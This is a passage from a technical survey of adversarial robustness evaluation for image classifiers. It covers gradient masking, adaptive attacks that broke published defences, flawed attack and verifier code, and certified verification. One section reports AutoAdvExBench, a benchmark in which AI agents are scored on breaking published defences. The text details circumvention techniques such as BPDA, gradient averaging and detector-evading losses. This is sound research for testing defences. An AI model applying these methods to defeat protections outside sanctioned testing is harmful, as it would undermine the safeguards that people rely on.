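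Changes this small suggest that AutoAttack finds nearly all the adversarial examples that other attacks of its kind can find on such networks. MultiTargeted is closely related to targeted APGD, though, so the two could easily miss the same images. AutoAttack's score is also repeatable, but that alone doesn't show that the attack misses little. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on one CIFAR-10 network, and the score averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, which is smaller than most of the changes above.

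For the other 82 networks the columns match, which may mean that further attacks failed or that nobody tried any. Sorting by the best known figure therefore slightly penalises developers who test their own networks more thoroughly. One network had 62.80% under AutoAttack, ahead of a rival with 62.79%, but fell a place when its developers' extra attack reduced its figure to 62.76%. Seven entries use a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), which makes the attack marginally easier to resist.

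The board also omits some published results, and its newest entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network would have ranked first by the best known figure, but it isn't listed.

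### Saving compute

A full AutoAttack run on the network in the seed test took 11.8 hours on one GPU. Robust networks take the longest to attack, so researchers who work on them have the most reason to take shortcuts.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. The step limit and the omission of FAB follow the code released with the leaderboard's top network. Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Four networks from the leaderboard can be used to check this estimate.

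| Network | Wang's shortened test | Leaderboard | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16 (1st) | 74.1% | 73.71% | +0.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (5th) | 71.3% | 70.69% | +0.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (9th) | 67.7% | 67.73% | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (43rd) | 58.0% | 57.61% | +0.4 |

The shorter attack can't explain these differences by itself. On the same images, a weaker attack should leave accuracy the same or higher, but using fewer images can move the score either way. For a network with 70% robust accuracy, a random sample of 2,500 of the 10,000 test images typically gives a score about 0.8 points too high or too low. In an extreme case, the tutorial that Croce and colleagues supply with their software runs only the two versions of APGD on 50 images and gets 52% for a network whose leaderboard score is 59.53%. The score is 7.5 points lower despite the weaker attack because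 each image counts for two points.

Comparisons within Wang's paper are safer because every network was tested on the same images. Wang's method, which replaces a network's final layer with one based on distances, raised the top network's score from 74.1% to 76.4% in this test, but the 76.4% isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%.

Leaving out FAB makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD alone came within 0.24 points of the full AutoAttack on each of the ten CIFAR-10 networks that scored highest at 8/255. On one network trained with the bilateral method, however, FAB lowered accuracy 2.4 points more than targeted APGD did, and all four attacks together lowered it another 1.8 points. Wang's new final layer also makes gradients unreliable, so Wang attacked two substitute networks with usable gradients and ran Square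 Attack on the real one.

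## When does a high score mean only that the attack was weak?

An attack that follows gradients can fail when they are as unreliable as those of Wang's network, even if every image has an adversarial example within the radius. This is called gradient masking. A masked network and a robust one can get the same score under PGD, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from a high score alone.

### A pixel that gets rounded

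Suppose a network's input is a single pixel. The network answers correctly when the pixel is below 0.7, and its loss equals the pixel's value. The pixel starts at 0.5, and the attack may change it by up to 0.3. The slope of the loss is 1 everywhere, so PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.7 in 20 steps and succeeds.

Now the developer rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network, which turns the loss into a staircase.

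| Pixel | Loss | Slope | Loss with rounding | Slope with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.7 (wrong answer) | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 (wrong answer) | 1 | 0.7 (wrong answer) | 0 |

If PGD starts from the original pixel, it gets a slope of 0 and never moves, so the image counts as safe and the network gets a perfect score. But rounding has made the network slightly less robust. Every value from 0.65 upwards now rounds to at least 0.7, so the change needed to fool the network has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

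Random starts between 0.2 and 0.8 would expose the problem here, since a quarter of them land above 0.65. But random starts would hardly help if the network made a mistake only when 20 such pixels all rounded to at least 0.7, because about one start in a trillion would succeed.

The attacker can instead repair the gradient. They still round the pixel when computing the loss, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged, an approximation that is off by at most 0.05. The slope is then 1 again, and PGD succeeds in 15 steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

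### Causes and warning signs

Athalye and colleagues sort masked gradients by cause and give a remedy for each.

| Type | Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shattered | An operation such as rounding has no useful derivative, or computer arithmetic makes the derivative wrong | BPDA |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the image or the network at random on every pass, so one gradient describes only one of many versions | Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random passes |
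| Vanishing or exploding | The image goes through a very long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back | Searching only among images that the chain leaves unchanged, so that the attacker can skip it |

They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an attack with many steps.
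- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the changes.
- Random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

The rounded pixel shows every sign except the one about FGSM, because FGSM fails there along with PGD. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as free of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list can't support that conclusion. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network.

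### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Here is one example of each type, at a radius of 0.031.

| Defence | Type of masking | Developers' accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
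| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000. The developers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples built on another network left 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. The corrected figure of 30% is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues give for Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding. The developers' network probably did worse because they trained it on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

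The developers of random resizing dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". But averaging the gradient over random choices reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack on an image counted as successful only if the network misclassified it all ten times.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. Its developers thought nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient would vanish on its way back through the generative model. BPDA avoids that path by computing the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

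### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. In 2017 almost no papers on defences included one, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these attacks were strong enough. They attacked thirteen defences from major conferences, nearly all already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. All the developers agreed that the new attacks worked, except one group that didn't reply.

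The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence. Complicated defences also tended to depend on one part. One defence passed its outputs through the function $\log(\exp(y))$, which equals $y$ in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. The defence failed once the attackers removed that function.

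Besides masked gradients, a poorly chosen loss can also make an attack weak. "The Odds are Odd" proposes a defence that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between its logits change in an unusual way. PGD pushes the wrong logit far above the others, which is the pattern the detector is designed to flag. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that would give an image similar logits to an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and none once they also averaged over the noise. Even a perfect search with the original loss would have failed, because that loss rewarded images that the detector could recognise.

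### A defence designed to mask gradients

The k-winners-take-all defence, which has already come up as an outlier in *AttackBench* and on RobustBench, masks gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative signals to zero, with one that keeps only the $k$ largest signals in each layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$$

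Here $N$ is the number of signals in the layer and $\gamma$ is the share it keeps. A layer of ten signals with $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps only the largest. If the top two are 3.00 and 2.99, a tiny change to the image can swap them, and the layer's output jumps from one position to another.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the top logits as they changed an image by up to 0.1%. The gap repeatedly jumped, staying roughly level in between, so the gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on. The defense's developers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Their black-box test used adversarial examples made on separately trained copies of the model, which often don't fool the original. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

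They then estimated the average slope over a region wide enough to contain many plateaus. On the staircase in the rounding example, the loss is 0.4 at a pixel value of 0.4 and 0.6 at 0.6, so comparing those two points gives the correct slope of 1, even though the slope at each point is 0. For the real network, they sampled 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, for a total of two million evaluations per image. This is 400 times the limit for Square Attack within AutoAttack.

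| Network with k-winners-take-all | Developers' test | AutoAttack | Best attack recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 13.1% | not reported | 0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 50.0% | not reported | 0.16% |
| DenseNet-121, on RobustBench | 52.4% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The figures of 0.16% and 7.40% are for different networks, so we can't use them to compare the averaging attack with repeated runs of Square Attack. A note on RobustBench gives the 0.16%, but RobustBench lists no run of the averaging attack on DenseNet-121. That network's true accuracy could therefore be far below 7.40%.

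The activation function probably prevented adversarial training from producing robustness. RobustBench lists two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks without it that keep 51.06% and 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, although their training methods were also different. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several defences. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, the network has nothing useful to learn from.

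### Masking that depends on the random seed

Developers can also produce masked gradients without intending to. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and KL measures how far two such lists differ. The second term rewards the network for giving similar outputs before and after an attack, much as logit pairing does. A network can achieve that by becoming robust, or by making its gradients useless to the attack that looks for the maximum.

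In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds.

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

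The unstable network scores 4.3 points higher than the other under PGD but almost ten points lower under AutoAttack. A researcher choosing between them by PGD score would have picked the worse one.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if Square Attack left accuracy at least eight points lower than PGD did. With $\beta = 3$, seven of ten runs were unstable with batches of 256 images, all ten with batches of 128, and none with batches of 512. A larger $\beta$ or a smaller learning rate also made instability rarer. In some unstable stretches of training, the network did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones.

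They propose monitoring a quantity called the first-order stationary condition. If $x^{(k)}$ is the point where the attack stopped and $g$ is the gradient there, it equals

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \big\langle x^{(k)} - x,\ g\big\rangle$$

This value is how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear around that point. A large value means the attack stopped too soon. In the unstable runs, the value jumped within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under PGD barely moved. Some networks recovered by themselves, and Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever the value gets too high.

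The measure works for jagged losses but not for flat ones. On the rounded pixel, $g$ is 0, so the formula gives 0, as it does when an attack has reached the maximum.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence introduced after 2020, is a stronger form of PixelDefend's idea. It adds noise to the incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The random noise and the long chain of denoising steps both make gradients hard to compute.

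DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as attacks improved. Its developers reported 71.29% in 2022. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on another purification method, reported that the best practice of 2023 lowered this to 51.13%. The paper's own attack, which used exact gradients, more steps and more averaging, lowered it to 45.83%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeded less often against such defences than PGD with averaged gradients, so AutoAttack would have been the wrong tool here.

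BPDA also does worse here than it did on PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that simple filters and JPEG compression barely change an image, so treating them as doing nothing is a good approximation. It is a poor one for a diffusion model, which considerably alters even an unattacked image.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that even the attacks meant to use exact gradients had computed them wrongly. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so attackers recompute the steps when computing the gradient. One common library rounds the time of each step, and attack code that ignored this could run the model at slightly different times during recomputation. Other code left out part of the gradient in "guided" defences, which compare the image with the original input as they clean it.

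Kassis and colleagues reran two existing attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. GDMP is similar to DiffPure but uses guidance. In the two middle columns, an image counts as lost if the network misclassifies it after any of ten random cleanings. In the last column, the network takes a majority vote over the ten.

| Defence | Attack | Earlier gradients, any of ten | Corrected, any of ten | Corrected, majority |
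| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Correcting the gradients lowered every score by at least 12 points under the same counting rule, but the counting rule matters about as much as the gradients. Kassis and colleagues applied the strictest rule to MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the image only as guidance. The gradient that earlier code left out was therefore the only link between the image and the answer. The defence's developers had reported a score of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%, counting an image as lost if any of 128 cleanings led to a mistake. Under that rule, an image that the network gets wrong only 2% of the time would have a 92% chance of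 being lost. With a majority vote the score was 25.78%, which is a fairer measure of how the defence would do if it voted, but is still far below the reported score.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which cut robust accuracy to 3.13% or less even with voting. It limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so its results aren't comparable with scores at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) confirms that this attack reduces the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion defences to 0.0% and reports that its own defence resists it much better. However, one of TARO's tests reuses adversarial examples built against an older defence, which is weak evidence, as k-winners-take-all showed.

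### When the attack had a bug

"Ensemble everything everywhere" proposes a defence that feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and adds a classifier to many of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest for each class. The paper supports the defence with AutoAttack results and with the network's gradients, which formed recognisable shapes such as cat-like features.

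In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the developers' original attack could find adversarial examples. They replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example near every image, then ran the attack. It should have succeeded on every image but did so on only 60%. They then built a stronger attack in stages and tried it on 100 images from each dataset.

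| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also a different loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence's randomness typically changes each figure by two or three points between runs, and testing only 100 images adds a sampling error of about three to five points. Both are small compared with a fall of 50 points. Removing CrossMax from the gradient computation had the largest effect on CIFAR-10. The recognisable gradients did not guarantee robustness.

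An earlier version of the same report wrongly put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), one of the defence's developers, explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so pixels could move by up to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction and now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate script. The MNIST challenge had required the same check from every entrant in 2017.

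Fort maintains that the defence keeps some robustness, and measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the network. This doesn't contradict the 13.8%, because it was measured on a different network and is only an upper bound, from an attack by the defence's own developer. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successful adversarial examples and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same "wrong" answers as the network. If such cases were common, the radius would be too large for a fair test, but two images are too few to show that.

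### Fixed tests and tailored ones

Fort's discovery is a good argument for standard tests such as AutoAttack. Many people have run and checked the same code, and the tester doesn't need to understand the defence. A tailored attack is new code each time, and a bug can make it too strong as well as too weak. It also takes expert time, so if one network has faced a determined attacker and another hasn't, the difference between their scores partly reflects how much effort went into attacking each one.

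The main objection is that developers can overfit to a fixed test, even in good faith. Suppose they try twenty versions of a defence and publish the one with the highest AutoAttack score. If some versions mask their gradients, the selection will favour those. AutoAttack caught the unstable TRADES networks, thanks to Square Attack, but it left 61.8% on a randomised defence that a tailored attack reduced to 11.3%. (RobustBench's ban on randomness would have kept that network off the board.)

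RobustBench's maintainers share this worry and invite adaptive attacks to prevent "overadaptation" to AutoAttack. They describe the two kinds of test as complementary. The two can be combined because a valid attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. If AutoAttack already leaves a defence with low accuracy, nobody needs to design an adaptive attack for it, so experts can spend their time on unfamiliar kinds of defence that score highly.

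### Can AI agents write the tailored attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break published defences. They searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described clearly different defences and came with code. Most of that code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 defences, rewritten to be easy to read, from an online course.

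The agent gets the paper, the code, the perturbation radius and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of those images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends that to PGD.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
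| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later, published version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did about equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones, so success on exercises is a poor guide to how well an agent attacks real defences.

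In the preprint, Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, succeeded with FGSM on 13 and broke 11. Old software caused many of the failures. None of the preprint's agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agent also never worked out how to repair a gradient that existed but pointed in a useless direction, a skill that an adaptive attack requires.

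No agent could be expected to score 100%, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack narrowly fails to meet the criterion of halving the network's accuracy. The criterion is also a poor measure of worst-case accuracy, because an agent can stop once it has halved the accuracy.

These success rates are out of date. Carlini's public results page for the benchmark, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Sonnet 3.7, and there don't seem to be any published results for models released in 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised new white-box attack algorithms, at least against language models, and that these outperformed the existing ones.

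## How close is the best attack to the true worst case?

Better attacks, whether people or AI agents write them, only lower the upper bound on a network's true worst-case accuracy. A bound from below needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer on an image. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, so

$$A_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; A_{\text{true}} \;\le\; A_{\text{best attack}}$$

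The gap between the two ends consists of undecided images, which no attack has defeated and no verifier has proved safe.

For one network on RobustBench, AutoAttack comes very close to the true worst case. The network's developers used CROWN-IBP, a training method that makes proofs easier, and proved 32.24% of the images safe. AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leaderboard's top network. RobustBench gives no certified figure for the other 97 robust networks.

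### Proving an image safe with intervals

The simplest kind of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron can take while the pixels stay within the limit. Here is an invented network with one pixel $x$ and two neurons, A and B. Both neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$A = \max(0,\ x-0.4) \qquad B = \max(0,\ 0.6-x)$$

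The correct class always has a logit of 0.6, and the only wrong class has a logit of $A+B$. The pixel starts at 0.5 and the attack radius is 0.3, so the pixel can take any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

1. The input to A, $x-0.4$, lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so A lies between 0 and 0.4.
2. The input to B, $0.6-x$, has the same range, so B also lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The wrong logit is therefore at most 0.8. This is above 0.6, so the proof fails.

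The image is still safe. A reaches 0.4 only when the pixel is at 0.8, and B only when it is at 0.2, so their sum never exceeds 0.4. The interval calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same pixel, and such errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

Splitting the pixel's range at 0.5 fixes the proof. In the darker half, A is at most 0.1 and B is at most 0.4. In the brighter half, A is at most 0.4 and B is at most 0.1. So the wrong logit is at most 0.5 in both halves, which is below 0.6.

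### Exact solvers and branch-and-bound

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by which ReLUs are on. The network is linear within each case, so its highest wrong logit there is easy to find.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Pixel | Wrong logit | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | on | 0.2 to 0.4 | $0.6-x$ | 0.4 |
| on | on | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| on | off | 0.6 to 0.8 | $x-0.4$ | 0.4 |
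| off | off | impossible | | |

This gives the exact answer, 0.4. But $k$ neurons that could each be on or off produce up to $2^k$ cases, so a large network needs a more efficient search.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the search to a standard optimisation solver. Suppose a ReLU's input $v$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. They describe its output $h$ with a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

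$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge v,\quad h \le u\,s,\quad h \le v - l\,(1-s)$$

Setting $s=0$ forces $h$ to be 0, and $s=1$ forces it to equal $v$. The solver looks for a permitted image on which a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds such an adversarial example or proves that there isn't one, for every image.

If $s$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve but allows combinations of outputs that the real network can't produce. In the example, the linear program happens to give the exact maximum of 0.4.

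Most leading verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting, a method called branch-and-bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole ball. If they are inconclusive, it splits the input range, or splits on whether an uncertain neuron is on or off, and computes bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found an adversarial example. Parts it has proved safe need no more splitting, so the search can end long before it reaches $2^k$ cases. β-CROWN, a widely used version, handles many parts at once on a GPU.

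*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) added constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. In the example, A and B can't both be off, so $s_A+s_B\ge 1$. BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), learns such constraints from parts of the search it has proved safe and reuses them in the rest.

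The running time depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons remain uncertain after the fast bounds. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each at a radius of 0.1. The one trained for provable robustness had 121 uncertain neurons per image on average, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The adversarially trained one had 546, and verification took 136 seconds. In principle, 546 uncertain neurons allow more than $10^{164}$ cases, but the solver needed no splits for at least half of the images. On others, it reached its 20-minute limit.

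The gap between the best attack and the certified bound depends on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound, usually one computed by interval bound propagation, so the network learns to keep its intervals narrow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports an MNIST network with 97.89% accuracy under PGD and 97.77% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, a gap of 12 images if the figures cover the full test set. Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so recent methods, including that of Melis and colleagues, combine the adversarial and certified losses.

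### Networks whose true accuracy we know

Tjeng and colleagues settled every MNIST test image for five networks, so we can count exactly how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

| Training | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | True worst-case accuracy | Images PGD missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 |
| Provable | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 |
| Provable | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 |
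| Provable | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 |
| Provable | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 |

PGD missed adversarial examples for more images as the radius grew. It was most likely to fail when an image's nearest adversarial example was almost a full radius away, probably because few starting points within the radius then lead to an adversarial example.

The attack behind these figures was fairly weak, because Tjeng and colleagues started PGD from only one random point per image in their analysis of the misses. In the MNIST challenge, which also used a radius of 0.3, the final leader succeeded on 452 more images than a single run of PGD with cross-entropy. Stronger attacks might therefore have succeeded on many of the 309 images in the table.

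For a larger adversarially trained network, even the exact solver left 300 images undecided at a radius of 0.1. The network's true worst-case accuracy at that radius is therefore known only to be between 92.79% and 95.79%.

### When the verifier is the weak side

A low certified accuracy may reflect the verifier's weakness more than the network's. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) tested an adversarially trained MNIST network on 500 images at a radius of 0.1. The network's accuracy under PGD was 95.2%. A linear relaxation certified 0.4%, while their own method, which also uses quadratic constraints on the neurons, certified 87.8% and took up to three hours per image on a GPU. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, at a quarter of the usual radius, accuracy under PGD was 64.0% and their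 method certified 32.8%.

BICCOS and β-CROWN later did better on the same group of networks, with a limit of 200 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | Under attack | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller, adversarial training | 2/255 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller, mixed training | 2/255 | 53.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
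| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial training | 2/255 | 65.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% |

A simpler version of BICCOS certified 76.5% of the test images on the MNIST network, which equals the network's accuracy under attack. The attack had therefore succeeded on every one of those images that could be attacked within the challenge's radius. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy rose from 32.8% to 54.5% in about four years, while accuracy under attack stayed near 65%. The two tests used different numbers of images, but most of the original gap seems to have come from weak proofs.

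The choice of verifier matters even more under the $\ell_2$ norm. On an MNIST network with an upper bound of 84%, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) certified 79.5%, while β-CROWN certified 0%. On one CIFAR-10 network with an upper bound of 98.5%, SDP-CROWN certified 33%, while its successor in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) certified 96.5%.

The time limit matters too. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, counted an image as not verified if the verifier hadn't settled it within 60 seconds, whereas Tjeng and colleagues gave their solver 20 minutes.

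All these networks are small compared with those on RobustBench, and the radii for CIFAR-10 are a quarter of the standard radius. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, but they have only two or three layers and the radius is 1/255. We can't infer from results on such networks how close AutoAttack comes to the true worst case for RobustBench's top entries.

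### Adversarial examples that strong attacks miss

An attack can also fail completely. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained each of 26 small networks to misclassify one chosen point near each of ten inputs, and used adversarial training to make it resist attacks everywhere else. For 206 of the resulting 260 inputs, neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack on those 206 inputs is therefore 100%, although true worst-case accuracy is 0%.

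The planted points are hard to find because they lie just inside the region where the network is wrong. On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was less than 0.001, although the radii were 0.2 and 0.5.

The networks are artificial, with two classes and random inputs of at most 75 numbers, so they don't show that ordinary training makes adversarial examples this hard to find.

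### What about the MNIST challenge network?

The challenge network's true worst-case accuracy is at most 88.00%. There doesn't seem to be any published certified accuracy for this network, so how far the true figure is below 88.00% is unknown.

The evidence is mixed. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, BICCOS closed the gap for a sample of images at the same radius, which suggests that good attacks can come very close. But the challenge network appears to use thresholds that hide adversarial examples from gradients, and new attacks were still defeating a few more images when the leaderboard closed. The challenge network's weights are public, so anyone could run a modern verifier on it.

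*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) reports an MNIST network with 89.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, and 93.1% under PGD. If the certified figure covers the same 10,000 test images and the proofs are correct, this network must be more robust than the challenge network at that radius, because the lower bound on its worst-case accuracy is above the upper bound on the challenge network's. The tradeoff is an accuracy of 96.6% on unaltered images.

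### When a proof is wrong

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it once, but checking a certificate usually means trusting the verifier's code, which can contain bugs. Zhou and colleagues built their networks to find such bugs, since any proof that a planted input is safe must be false.

Tests with planted inputs found bugs in three of four verifiers. α,β-CROWN, the toolbox that contains β-CROWN and BICCOS, "proved" all ten planted inputs safe on two networks when it split on neurons. So did NeuralSAT, which uses the same library to calculate bounds. The library calculated bounds as if the windows in an average-pooling layer always sat edge to edge, and it gave no warning when they didn't and the bounds were wrong. The bug affected only networks with average pooling, and the library's developers have fixed it. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, made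 29 false claims on 30 planted inputs across three networks, for reasons that are still unclear.

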